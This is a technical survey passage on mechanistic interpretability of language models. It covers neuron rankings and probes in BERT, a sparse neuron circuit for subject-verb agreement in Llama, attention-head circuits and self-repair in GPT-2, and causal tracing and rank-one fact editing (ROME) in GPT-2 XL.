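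Slobodkin and colleagues found this reversal in the 12-layer BERT. Grammatical relations had a lower expected layer than names in every range of distances, but relations spanning at least nine tokens had a higher expected layer than names spanning three to five. By varying the distances in each task's data, they could obtain 196 of the 5,040 possible rankings of seven tasks, so BERT's layers still rule out most rankings. Comparing tasks at equal distances, or at least with the same mixture of distances, avoids the problem.

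Distance also mattered in the LSTM, where ablating cell 776 badly hurt performance on some sentences but not on others. An average over all sentences can therefore be misleading for both single neurons and whole layers.

### Ranking the dimensions within a layer

There are many possible groups of dimensions between one neuron and a whole layer. Researchers usually look for a good one by ranking all the dimensions and keeping the top few. The studies that follow call every dimension a neuron, although the dimensions in BERT are embedding dimensions.

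Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018), in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, ranked dimensions in LSTM translation and language models. They trained a linear probe with weights $\theta$ by minimizing

$$-\sum_i \log P_\theta(l_i \mid x_i) + \lambda_1\|\theta\|_1 + \lambda_2\|\theta\|_2^2,$$

where $l_i$ is the correct label for word $x_i$. The $\lambda_1$ term pushes small weights to zero, and the $\lambda_2$ term spreads weight over dimensions that carry similar information. A dimension ranks high if its weight is large, positive or negative. The ranking therefore depends partly on the two penalties. With only the first, a probe might give all the weight to one of two nearly identical dimensions and make the other look irrelevant.

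For English parts of speech in a translation model, the probe was 93.5% accurate with all dimensions. When Dalvi and colleagues set all but the top tenth of dimensions to zero, accuracy fell to 69.8%, compared with 15.8% when they kept only the bottom tenth. But new probes reached 89.1% when trained on the top tenth alone and 80.6% when trained on the bottom tenth. Setting dimensions to zero makes the information look much more concentrated than it is, because the original probe's weights were learned with all dimensions present. Even the full probe did only slightly better than giving each word its most frequent label, which was 91.6% accurate.

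How widely the information was spread also depended on the category. For names of months, a couple of dimensions accounted for a quarter of the probe's total weight, while for nouns and verbs it took several dozen.

A ranking by individual weights may still miss dimensions that work well together. There are about 2 × 10²² ways to choose 10 dimensions from BERT's 768, too many to train a probe for each. Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020), in *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*, avoided this by assuming that the vectors for each label, such as singular or plural, follow a multivariate normal distribution. After estimating the means and covariances once, they could get the distribution for any subset of dimensions by deleting the entries for the others. Their method picks the best dimension, then repeatedly adds the one that improves the set most. Choosing 10 dimensions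 this way takes 7,635 comparisons. In tests on 36 languages, capturing most of the grammatical information took more dimensions in BERT than in fastText, an older method that represents words without their context.

However, some dimensions are not normally distributed, and adding one can make the probe perform worse. *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* (2022) notes that the probe itself must cause this drop, because an extra dimension can never reduce the information available.

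### Dimensions that encode number and dimensions that the model uses

Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, compared these two rankings with a simpler one of their own. They averaged the vectors of all words with each label and ranked dimensions by how much the averages differ:

$$r = \sum_{z,z'} |q(z) - q(z')|.$$

Here $q(z)$ is the average vector for label $z$. For grammatical number, the score is essentially the difference between the singular and plural averages. The experiments covered nine languages and three layers of a multilingual BERT, with 156 combinations of language, grammatical property and layer.

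Earlier studies had judged a ranking of dimensions by the accuracy of the probe that produced it. Antverg and Belinkov tested each ranking with both the linear and the normal-distribution probe, along with reversed and random rankings. Every proper ranking did better than a random one, and the random one better than every reversed one, in only about half of the 156 cases. In many of the other cases, one probe with a random or even reversed ranking was more accurate than the other probe with its own best ranking. High accuracy could therefore come from a good probe with a bad ranking. The normal-distribution probe was often more accurate, but it was also better at memorizing random labels, which explains part of its advantage. Its ranking was still good for small groups of dimensions, where even the linear probe did better with that ranking than with the one it had produced itself.

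They then tested whether BERT uses the top dimensions. Setting dimensions to zero was uninformative, since they could remove about 400 of the 768 in layer 2 without changing the output. Shifting them worked better. To turn a singular word into a plural one, they added a multiple of the plural average minus the singular average to the chosen dimensions:

$$h_k \leftarrow h_k + \alpha_k\,\big(q(z')_k - q(z)_k\big).$$

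An intervention succeeded if BERT output the same word in a different grammatical form, such as "slept" instead of "sleeps". For Spanish gender in layer 2, shifting 50 dimensions from the simple ranking succeeded in 37% of cases, and setting the same 50 to zero never succeeded. For Spanish number in layer 12, the simple ranking succeeded in 40% of cases with 80 dimensions. The linear ranking reached 23% with 150 dimensions, and the normal-distribution ranking reached 16% with 140.

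So the ranking that helped the probes least worked best for changing BERT's output. Antverg and Belinkov conclude that the dimensions that encode a property overlap with those the model uses for it but are not the same. This is plausible, but the test favors their ranking, because that ranking selects the dimensions that the intervention shifts furthest. The shifts were also large, with multipliers of up to 8, and may produce values that never otherwise occur in BERT. And BERT's input included the word it was supposed to output, so the experiment tests how BERT represents a word's form more than how it finds the right form for a subject.

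### A small agreement circuit in Llama

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) returned to studying subject-verb agreement with single neurons, this time in Llama 3.1 8B, a transformer with 8 billion parameters. It has 32 layers with 14,336 MLP neurons each, about 459,000 in total.

In earlier studies of circuits, learned features performed much better than what the studies called neurons. But these "neurons" were coordinates of the MLP's output, each of which mixes all 14,336 activations in its layer. Arora and colleagues instead used the activations themselves, which, unlike the output, have a privileged basis, and the resulting circuits were about 100 times smaller.

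Their test used pairs of inputs such as "The parents" and "The parent", including longer ones in which another noun or a relative clause separates subject and verb. The outcome $m$ is the score of the right verb form minus that of the wrong one. Patching hundreds of thousands of neurons one at a time would be slow, so they estimated each neuron's effect from gradients:

$$\mathrm{RelP}_v = \big(v(x) - v(x')\big)\,\frac{\partial m_{\text{lin}}}{\partial v}.$$

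The first factor is how much neuron $v$ changes between the two inputs, and the second is how strongly the outcome depends on it. The subscript "lin" means that the gradient is calculated in a simplified model, which keeps the attention weights and the divisor in each normalization step fixed at their values for the current input. The simplified model also fixes the factor, between 0 and 1, by which the nonlinear function SiLU multiplies its input. For example, SiLU turns an input of 2 into 1.76, so the simplified model treats it as multiplication by 0.88.

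A neuron in Llama multiplies two sums that both depend on the residual stream. In the simplified model, raising the input by 1% raises each sum by 1% and their product by about 2%, so the calculation would count the effect twice. Arora and colleagues therefore halve the gradient at this step. The calculation takes one backward pass, whereas the usual method, integrated gradients, took ten in their experiments.

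They ranked the neurons on 300 pairs of inputs and tested the top ones on 40 new pairs in the original, unsimplified model. If $m(C)$ is the outcome when all neurons outside a circuit $C$ are at their average activation, $m(M)$ the outcome for the full model, and $m(\varnothing)$ the outcome when every neuron is at its average, then

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

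A perfect circuit scores 1. A second measure, completeness, is calculated the opposite way, by setting only the circuit's neurons to their averages. A perfect circuit should score 0 on this measure, since nothing outside the circuit should help with the task.

Counting a neuron separately at each token position, on the order of 100 neurons were enough to control agreement, and about 200 gave nearly perfect values on both measures. With integrated gradients, circuits of neurons were still somewhat larger than circuits of sparse autoencoder features, but with the new method they were about the same size. The result also held in two Gemma 2 models, and when the ranking used only one input from each pair. Using neurons also avoids the reconstruction error of autoencoders.

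These circuits contain only MLP neurons. The attention heads, which carry information about the subject to later positions, keep working during the tests, so the count of 200 neurons leaves out part of the mechanism. When Arora and colleagues selected connections instead of neurons, they had to keep about 100,000 of them to reach a faithfulness of over 80%.

This weakens one of the older arguments for learned features. Circuits made of neurons had seemed much larger mainly because researchers had measured the wrong coordinates, and a better attribution method removed the rest of the gap. This doesn't show that each neuron has a clear meaning, which is still disputed. One neuron in layer 17 responds to plural nouns in several languages. But another in layer 30 has high positive values at the end of English phrases such as "Chen and Sandino" and negative values on plural forms in other languages.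 Its connection to number is understandable, but few people would guess it from the phrases alone.

The circuit also gives some support to the idea that processing follows an order across layers. At the subject and the word after it, the important neurons are mostly in the middle layers and encode the noun's number. At the last word before the verb, they are in very late layers and encode the upcoming verb's form. This is the order of steps within a single behavior, and the evidence for it comes from the neurons' estimated effects on the output, not from what a probe can decode.

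### From Dallas to Austin

Agreement needs only one piece of information about the subject. Arora and colleagues also tried a task with an intermediate step, asking the chat version of the same model 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" An earlier study had used learned features to trace how a model answers such a question, and found separate groups of features for Dallas, Texas and Austin.

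For the Dallas question, the attribution method selected 257 neurons. Arora and colleagues used automatic descriptions of what activates each neuron to pick out 23 by hand and sort them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". They then multiplied each group's activations by a number between −4 and 4. Every group except "state" changed the model's top answer, in ways that fit the group's label. For example, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states.

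One neuron in layer 23, from the "say a capital" group, had a large effect across the whole set of questions. Changing its activation alone made the model answer most of them with the state instead of its capital. This is good evidence that a single neuron can have a consistent role in a large language model.

The account of the full circuit is less certain, because the 23 neurons are less than a tenth of those selected. Arora and colleagues chose them because their descriptions were meaningful, and had already excluded 12 neurons that are active on every task. The steering experiments support the labels of five groups but do not explain the other 234 neurons. Automatic descriptions can also miss a neuron's role. In a similar experiment with addition, one neuron mattered mainly when the sum ended in 7, but its description was about years in texts on American presidents and history.

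A neuron can also have a strong effect without being easy to interpret. *Do we need sparsity afterall?*, a short exploratory project on Gemma 2 2B, found that most neurons had diffuse activations with no obvious pattern. Yet patching a single neuron in layer 19 raised the probability of "Sacramento" from almost zero to 15% on a prompt that normally leads to "Austin". Neurons with large estimated effects tended to have sharper activation peaks than average, which made some of them easier to interpret by comparing their activations across several similar prompts.

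## Attention heads and attention layers in GPT-2

The agreement circuit in Llama did not include attention heads, even though neurons at a verb's position can get information about the verb's subject only through heads. Much of what researchers know about heads comes from GPT-2, whose small version has 144 heads.

### Why the division into heads is not arbitrary

The sum over heads that Elhage and colleagues describe is exact. Written out in full, apart from constant offsets, an attention sublayer's output at token position $t$ is

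$$\mathrm{Attn}(x)_t = \sum_{h=1}^{12}\,\sum_{s \le t} A^h_{ts}\, W_O^h W_V^h\, x_s .$$

Here $x_s$ is the normalized stream at position $s$, $W_V^h$ maps its 768 numbers to 64, and $W_O^h$ maps those 64 back to 768. $A^h_{ts}$ is the weight that head $h$ at position $t$ gives to position $s$.

Rotating the residual stream does not disturb this division. If every $x_s$ becomes $Qx_s$ and the weights change to match, a head's contribution becomes

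$$(QW_O^h)(W_V^hQ^\top)(Qx_s) = Q\,(W_O^hW_V^h\,x_s).$$

Rotating the embedding space replaces each embedding dimension with a mixture of the original ones, but it rotates each head's contribution as a whole and moves nothing from one head to another. The attention weights stay the same because they depend only on inner products, which a rotation preserves. The heads remain separate because each one converts its own scores into weights that add up to one, and this step is nonlinear. No such step separates the 64 numbers inside a head. We can multiply them by any invertible matrix and undo the change in $W_O^h$, so they are as arbitrary as embedding dimensions.

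This makes a head a well-defined part of the network, but it doesn't guarantee that each head has one role. The heads' effects on the final answer also may not be additive, because later layers respond nonlinearly to the sum of the heads' outputs.

### Gender bias in heads and in single dimensions

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, measured how attention heads and embedding dimensions (which they call neurons) affect gender bias in several sizes of GPT-2. After "The nurse said that", one model gives "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a he-to-she ratio of 0.14. After "The man said that", the ratio is 13.1. The total effect of changing "nurse" to "man" is the relative increase in this ratio, 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6.

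To find out how much of this passes through a unit $z$, they split the change in two:

$$\text{direct} = \frac{y(\text{man},\, z_{\text{nurse}})}{y(\text{nurse})} - 1, \qquad \text{indirect} = \frac{y(\text{nurse},\, z_{\text{man}})}{y(\text{nurse})} - 1.$$

The direct effect is measured by changing the word to "man" while holding the unit at its old value. The indirect effect is measured by keeping the original word and giving the unit the value it would have had after "man". This is activation patching, with the effect expressed as a ratio instead of a difference.

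The experiments on heads used longer sentences, such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". The continuation "was caring" fits the nurse, and "was screaming" fits the farmer. Vig and colleagues changed "she" to "he" and patched the attention weights from the pronoun to the earlier words. In GPT-2 small, the total effect was 0.25, meaning that the ratio rose by 25% on average, for the 87 sentences left after they dropped those with small or negative effects. For all 160 sentences, the rise was about 12%.

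Most of the indirect effect came from a few heads in the middle layers. Patching ten heads had as much effect as patching all 144, and the first six heads that a step-by-step search selected were in layers 4 and 5. Patching all the heads in one layer at a time also had the most effect in the middle layers. But the heads in those layers behaved differently from one another, which a score for a whole layer would not have revealed. One in layer 5 attended from the pronoun to the stereotypical candidate, here the nurse, while one in layer 4 attended to the other candidate.

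When Vig and colleagues patched single dimensions, they found the strongest effects in a different location, the embeddings and the first layer. They patched the activations at the occupation word in 2,873 short sentences like "The nurse said that". Patching about 4% of the dimensions matched the effect of patching all of them, and 57% of that 4% were in the embeddings and first layer. In GPT-2 small, the separate effects of all dimensions added up to 4.0, but patching them together had an effect of 112.3. For heads, the sum and the joint effect differed by at most 11.3%.

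The experiments on heads and dimensions used different sentences, patched positions and kinds of patch, so their results don't show that the bias is in the middle layers for heads and in the first layers for dimensions. Replacing the early representation of "nurse" with that of "man" is almost the same as changing the word, so a large effect in the first layers is unsurprising. The experiment on heads measured how the model connects a pronoun with one of two people, which it can't do until it has processed both. To isolate the influence of the unit, one would have to test heads and dimensions on the same sentences.

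### A circuit of 26 heads

The best-known study of heads, *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct answer is "Mary", the indirect object, which the model can find by ignoring the name that occurs twice. Over 100,000 such sentences, the logit difference (the correct name's score minus the repeated name's score) averaged 3.56, and the correct name scored higher in 99.3% of them.

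The researchers worked backward from the output with a method they call path patching. They replaced a head's output with its output for a similar sentence containing three unrelated names, but only along a chosen path. To find the heads that affect the output directly, they let the change reach the final scores and kept all other heads as they were. Five heads stood out. The researchers then looked for the heads that influence those heads, and so on. They ended up with 26 heads in seven classes (layers are numbered from 0 to 11):

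| Class | Heads | Layers | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token | 3 | 0, 3 | attend from the second "John" to the first and record its position |
| Previous token | 2 | 2, 4 | copy information about the first "John" to the next word, "went" |
| Induction | 4 | 5, 6 | attend from the second "John" to "went" and signal that the name has occurred before |
| S-inhibition | 4 | 7, 8 | carry this signal from the second "John" to the last word, "to" |
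| Name mover | 3 | 9, 10 | attend from "to" to "Mary" and raise the score for that name |
| Negative name mover | 2 | 10, 11 | lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | 9, 10, 11 | contribute more when the name movers are missing |

The S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) do not output a name. They change what the name movers look for, so that these attend less to "John" and more to "Mary". They do this with two signals, one for the position of the first "John" and one for the name itself. The researchers separated the two by patching in outputs from sentences in which one or both signals were different. The resulting logit difference was approximately

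$$2.31\,S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\,S_{\text{tok}},$$

where each $S$ is 1 for the original signal and −1 for the reverse, and $S_{\text{tok}}$ is 0 for an unrelated name. With the position reversed and the name intact, the formula gives −1.32, and the measured value was −0.99. Reversing the position alone therefore makes the model prefer "John". The heads mostly pass on a pointer to a place in the sentence, not a copy of the name.

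When the researchers replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with an average, the remaining 26 heads reached 87% of the full logit difference. If GPT-2 finds the answer by detecting duplicate names, mentioning Mary twice should confuse it. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" raised the rate at which GPT-2 preferred the wrong name from 0.7% to 23%, whereas an extra mention of John lowered it to 0.4%. The circuit is only part of the mechanism, because the study did not explain the MLPs. Removing any one MLP after the first layer did little harm, but removing all of those later MLPs made the task impossible.

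*HydraHead* (2026) cites the circuit as evidence that heads are fine-grained enough to describe a multi-step computation, and treats it as part of a broader pattern of specialized heads.

Ablating whole layers would have missed much of this. Layer 10 contains a name mover, a negative name mover, four backups and six heads outside the circuit. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of patching each head separately. Patching the name mover in layer 10 lowered the logit difference by 0.38, and patching each of the four backups lowered it by between 0.05 and 0.18. Patching the negative name mover raised it by 1.25. These six effects add up to an increase of 0.42. If patching the six heads together had the same total effect, layer 10 would seem to hinder the task, even though its name mover writes the correct answer.

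### Heads that a model can lose

Other experiments make heads look less essential. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, removed heads from BERT and from an English-to-French translation transformer. The part of the translation model that reads the English sentence has 96 self-attention heads. Removing a single head changed translation quality significantly for only eight of them, and for four of those eight the translations improved.

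Most layers also worked about as well with one head as with all of them. The clearest exception was the last of the layers that connect the French output to the English input. The full model scored 36 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, and keeping only that layer's best head lowered the score by 13.6 points.

Removing heads throughout the model was riskier. Michel and colleagues ranked the heads by how sensitive the model's error was to each one, then removed the least important first. They could remove about 20% of the translation model's heads and 40% of BERT's without noticeable harm, but performance fell sharply when they removed more. So although 92% of the 96 heads seemed dispensable when removed one at a time, removing most of them together harmed the model.

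In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) gave each head a gate and penalized the model for keeping gates open. In an English-Russian model, this removed 38 of the 48 encoder heads and lowered the BLEU score by only 0.15 points. Heads with recognizable roles were removed last. This supports using heads as units, since the model's performance tends to depend on the heads that people can describe. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) reports a similar result in a toy model, which could be pruned to about one head per hidden feature.

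These were not GPT-2 models, but the difference between removing one head and removing many also matters there. Suppose heads A and B each add 2 to the score of the right answer, and a later layer caps the total at 2:

$$Y = \min(a + b,\, 2).$$

$Y$ is 2 with both heads present, 2 with only A or only B removed, and 0 with both removed. Removing one head at a time makes each head look unimportant, even though together they account for the entire score. The interaction is the joint effect minus the two separate effects, 2 − 0 − 0 = 2. If we start with both heads removed, restoring either one brings back the full 2 points. Separate ablations therefore understate the heads' contributions, while separate restorations overstate them, since the two effects of 2 add up to twice the actual score.

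Testing every combination of heads becomes impractical as the groups get larger. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads and 487,344 groups of three, and the name movers are already a group of three.

### How other parts compensate

Removing heads from GPT-2 can change what other heads do, whereas B in the toy example does the same thing with or without A. In the indirect object circuit study, removing all three name movers at once reduced the logit difference by only 5%. The negative name movers suppressed the answer less, and other heads wrote more strongly in favor of "Mary". The study found the backup name movers this way, and suggested that dropout during training had made the model robust to missing heads.

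McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the same kind of compensation in a 7-billion-parameter DeepMind model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the only cause. They ablated entire attention layers while the model completed factual statements, and measured each layer's direct effect, meaning how much its output raises the score of the model's top answer, leaving aside its influence on later layers. After an ablation, a later attention layer often contributed more. Late MLPs, which normally lower the top answer's score, lowered it less. At the middle layers, the two changes together made up for about 70% of the loss.

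Using larger units therefore doesn't remove the problem. It only moves the compensation from other heads to other layers.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, returned to single heads and tested several families of models on ordinary text. They defined self-repair as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE},$$

the change in the correct token's score minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 to the score and replacing its output lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed it, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from one token to the next. Sometimes the model did better without the head.

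Perhaps 30% of this repair came from the final normalization step, not from other heads. A head that raises the correct token's score often writes in a direction similar to the rest of the stream, so removing it shortens the vector. The normalization then divides by a smaller number, which amplifies everything that remains. Suppose the correct token's score is 10, the head contributes 0.5, and the divisor shrinks enough to raise all scores by 2%. The score without the head is then 9.5 × 1.02 = 9.69, a loss of 0.31 instead of 0.5. No other component has compensated for the missing head in this example, although the ablation score alone would make it look as if one had.

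In newer models, layers may partly cancel each other even without an ablation. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what neighboring layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, the average cosine similarity was about −0.2, so each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous one wrote. When they changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer adjusted its correction. Ablating a layer in such a model also removes the reason for the next layer's correction, and the resulting change in that layer can look like compensation. Part of a layer's output may also never get beyond the next layer.

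They did not find this pattern in GPT-2 or in Microsoft's Phi models, and they suggest that these models' use of dropout may explain the difference. A finding about the role of layers in GPT-2 may not carry over to Llama.

### Heads with several jobs and jobs with several heads

A head can also be too large a unit. On repeated sequences of random tokens, the induction heads in the indirect object circuit find the previous occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it. In the circuit, their output instead gives the S-inhibition heads the position of the first "John". The S-inhibition heads carry both the position and the name. Separating such signals within a head requires patching subspaces, which has its own problems.

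*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes a head in a four-layer transformer that has different functions in different contexts. Ablating such a head disrupts all its functions at once, so you can't tell from the result which one was responsible for the effect. According to the same paper, heads seem to become more polysemantic as models grow, which would make GPT-2 small an unusually favorable case for studying individual heads.

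*What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?* (2025) tests directly for polysemantic heads. It removes one head at a time from an image-generating model and checks how well the model still distinguishes a red square from a blue one, or one shape from another. A head counts as polysemantic if removing it significantly affects more than one such feature. This is a useful first test, but it would also flag a head that does one very general job, such as gathering information from the whole image.

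Several heads can also share one function. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) divides a model's weights into small units and finds that the units in attention layers usually span several heads, even for a behavior as simple as attending to the previous token. If so, attributing that behavior to one head leaves out the other heads' contributions, and listing every head involved may include much that is unrelated to the behavior.

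One remedy is to train a sparse autoencoder on the attention layer as a whole. In GPT-2 small, one can stack the 64 numbers from each of the 12 heads into a vector of 768 and learn features from that. Each learned direction then has 12 blocks, one per head:

$$d = (d^1, d^2, \dots, d^{12}).$$

If almost all of its length is in $d^7$, the feature belongs to one head. If it is spread over several blocks, the heads share it. Two features can also use the same block, as they would if the head were polysemantic. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) presents autoencoders as a way to also identify what drives a head's attention weights. However, the features of an attention layer's output do not by themselves explain why a head attended where it did, and the autoencoders have reconstruction errors here as they do elsewhere.

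The architecture can also affect how well heads work as units of analysis. Many newer models use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share key and value matrices but each head has its own query matrix. Engineers adopted it to save memory and time, but *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) reports that it also makes circuits easier to trace in large models. This is a reason to doubt that heads always become harder to interpret as models grow.

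### Removing sets of heads

Vaidvanathan and colleagues used the indirect object circuit to measure how heads depend on one another. They patched activations between 1,000 normal sentences and matching sentences with three unrelated names. Patching all 26 heads of the circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, more than the 3.68 drop from patching all 144 heads in the model.

The 118 heads outside the circuit explain this odd result. Patching them lowered the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit was intact, so they had been favoring the correct name. When the circuit was already disabled, patching them raised the difference by 1.08, so they had been favoring the wrong name. A single score for these heads therefore can't describe both effects.

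The results also depended heavily on the direction of patching. When the researchers patched the normal output of one layer 9 name mover into a run on the three-name sentence, it restored more of the logit difference (2.58) than any other head. Removing that head from a normal run lowered the difference by only 0.29, the 12th-largest effect. Removing the duplicate token, previous token and induction heads from a normal run had a clear effect, but restoring one of them did almost nothing, because the sentence with three different names contained no duplicate for the other heads to act on.

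The choice of sentences also matters. Vaidvanathan and colleagues proved that the interaction between a head and the rest of the model has an upper limit, which shrinks as the two inputs become more alike. If the inputs differ by only one word, a head's effect may depend little on the direction of patching. They use this limit to explain why direct and indirect effects roughly added up to the total in Vig and colleagues' study, which changed only a pronoun. Even so, when they ranked heads by their effect on gender bias, the rankings from the two directions agreed only moderately, with a correlation of 0.60.

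Their results also complicate the account of the backup heads. One backup head, in layer 10, had an effect of 0.05 in the normal model and 0.31 after the name movers were removed, as expected of a backup. But three of the four backups that most resemble name movers had nearly the same effect with or without the name movers. The two sets of results don't contradict each other, because the original study measured only the heads' direct effects on the output and used average activations for its ablations. But they suggest that "backup" describes a head's behavior in a particular experiment better than it describes a permanent role.

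Circuit benchmarks mostly do not test for such dependencies. According to *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026), the standard benchmarks, which include the indirect object task, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions, score a circuit by its faithfulness. But a worse explanation can score higher on faithfulness. The original study compared its 26 heads with a simpler circuit that had no backup or negative name movers. The simpler circuit came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, while the 26 heads fell short by 0.46.

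The simpler circuit did worse on completeness, which here requires a circuit $C$ and the full model $M$ to respond alike when both lose the same heads $K$:

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)| \approx 0,$$

where $F$ is the average logit difference. After the loss of a random set of heads or a whole class, the full model often did much better than the simpler circuit, because it still had its backups. The 26-head circuit passed these tests. But when the researchers searched for the most damaging sets, they found some for which even its logit difference was off by as much as 3.09, nearly the full 3.56.

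Some benchmarks avoid uncertainty about the right answer by using small transformers compiled from known programs. Vaidvanathan and colleagues checked 129 of them and found practically no interaction between components in 99. A method that tests heads one at a time can therefore do well on these models and still miss a backup head in GPT-2.

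## Where a language model stores a fact

Given the words "The Space Needle is in downtown", GPT-2 XL, the version of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters, predicts "Seattle". The prompt does not mention Seattle, so the model cannot work out the answer from the prompt alone, as it can in the tasks with names and verb forms, and the connection between the Space Needle and Seattle must come from its weights.

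The question of where a language model stores a fact can mean three things: where the information passes on its way to the answer, what carries it, or where an edit to the model would change the answer. Experiments on layers mostly address where the information passes, and experiments on neurons address what carries it. Experiments on directions, which include the best-known method of rewriting facts, show where an edit works. Researchers have often treated the answer to one of these questions as the answer to another.

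### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, treat a fact as a subject (the Space Needle), a relation (its location) and an object (Seattle). Their method, causal tracing, is a form of activation patching with three runs of the model:

1. In the clean run, the model reads the normal prompt, and the researchers save its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens. The noise has three times the standard deviation of ordinary embeddings, so the model can hardly tell what the subject is and usually gets the answer wrong.
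3. In the restoration run, they add the same noise but put back the clean activation at one token position and one layer. The rest of the computation then continues normally.

If restoring the activation brings the probability of "Seattle" back up, that activation must carry information that the noise destroyed. The indirect effect is the size of this rise.

In an example from *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), noise lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. If restoring one activation raised it to 0.301, the indirect effect would be 0.3.

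Across 1,000 facts, noise lowered the probability of the correct object in GPT-2 XL by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream at a single position and layer recovered up to 8.7 points. Recovery was large at the last token of the prompt in the final layers, which is unsurprising because the model makes its prediction there. It was also large at the last token of the subject ("le", if the model splits "Needle" into "Need" and "le") in the middle layers, around layer 15 of 48.

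The residual stream contains everything that earlier layers have added, so a large effect at layer 15 does not show which sublayer produced the information. Meng and colleagues therefore restored the outputs of MLP and attention sublayers separately. At the last subject token, the MLPs' effect peaked at 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. At the end of the prompt, attention had the larger effect.

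Meng and colleagues also restored the stream at the last subject token while holding the later MLPs at that token to their corrupted outputs. Restoring the stream at the lowest layers then had almost no effect, but restoring it at higher layers worked nearly as well as before. Holding the attention sublayers to their corrupted outputs did not produce this pattern. This suggests that the middle MLPs take in the subject's name and produce information about it, and that the stream already carries this information by the higher layers. Meng and colleagues proposed that attention then copies the information to the end of the prompt.

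### One layer or a window of layers

The figures for MLPs come from restoring several neighboring layers together. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compared this with restoring each MLP in GPT-2 XL on its own and adding up the effects. For windows of 3, 5 and 10 layers, the peak effect from joint restoration was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the peak from the sums. Restoring single layers produced only a weak peak, at layer 15.

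Measuring effects as probabilities can create such a gap even if two layers do not interact. Suppose the model chooses between two answers, the right one is 4 points behind in score, and restoring either of two layers adds 2 points. The probability of the right answer starts at 0.02. Restoring one layer raises it to 0.12, a gain of 0.10, but restoring both raises it to 0.50, a gain of 0.48. This can't be the whole explanation, because Zhang and Nanda usually also found a gap when they measured scores. They suggest that restoring a window may also stop corrupted information from flowing between the layers inside it, or that several layers may perform one step together. In either case, the unit of analysis is the whole window, and its effect should not be attributed to its middle layer.

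The peak also depends on how researchers damage the prompt. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the subject with another real one, such as the Eiffel Tower with the Colosseum, the clear peak around layer 16 almost disappeared. Across window sizes, noise produced peaks two to five times as high as replacement did. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the model in ways that ordinary text doesn't. In the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, the name mover heads normally put 58% of their attention on the correct name. With noise on the repeated name, they put 26% on the correct name and 21% on the other one. Restoring the S-inhibition heads, which normally guide the name movers' attention, only partly corrected this.

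Zhang and Nanda do not call the noise results an illusion, and in some arithmetic tasks replacement gave the sharper peak. The two kinds of damage also remove different information. Replacing one landmark with another preserves the information that the subject is a landmark, but noise can destroy it. Some of what the middle MLPs restore after noise may therefore be general information about the kind of subject, not the particular fact.

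### Rewriting a fact with a rank-one edit

Meng and colleagues tested whether the middle MLPs store facts by changing the weights of one of them. Their method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), treats the MLP's output matrix $W$ as a memory that returns a value for each key. The key $k$ is the vector of all the MLP's neuron activations at the last token of the subject, and the value $Wk$ is what the MLP adds to the residual stream. A fact is thus a relation between two whole vectors, and no single neuron has to represent it.

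Suppose the aim is to move the Space Needle to Paris. ROME first calculates the key $k_*$ by averaging the activations for "Space Needle" after various random beginnings. It then searches for a value $v_*$ that makes the model predict "Paris" when the MLP outputs it at that token. An extra term in the search discourages changes to what the model predicts after "Space Needle is a", so that the tower does not turn into something else. Finally, ROME replaces the matrix with

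$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*},$$

where $C$ describes which directions the keys usually occupy in Wikipedia text. Multiplying by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. The change to $W$ is a column times a row, which is why its rank is one.

Under this formula, an edit can also affect other subjects. If $C$ is the identity and $k_*$ has length 1, the output for another key $k$ changes by $(k_*^\top k)(v_* - Wk_*)$. A subject whose key has an inner product of 0.6 with the Space Needle's key would receive 60% of the change. The factor $C^{-1}$ reduces these side effects by making the edit depend less on directions that many keys share.

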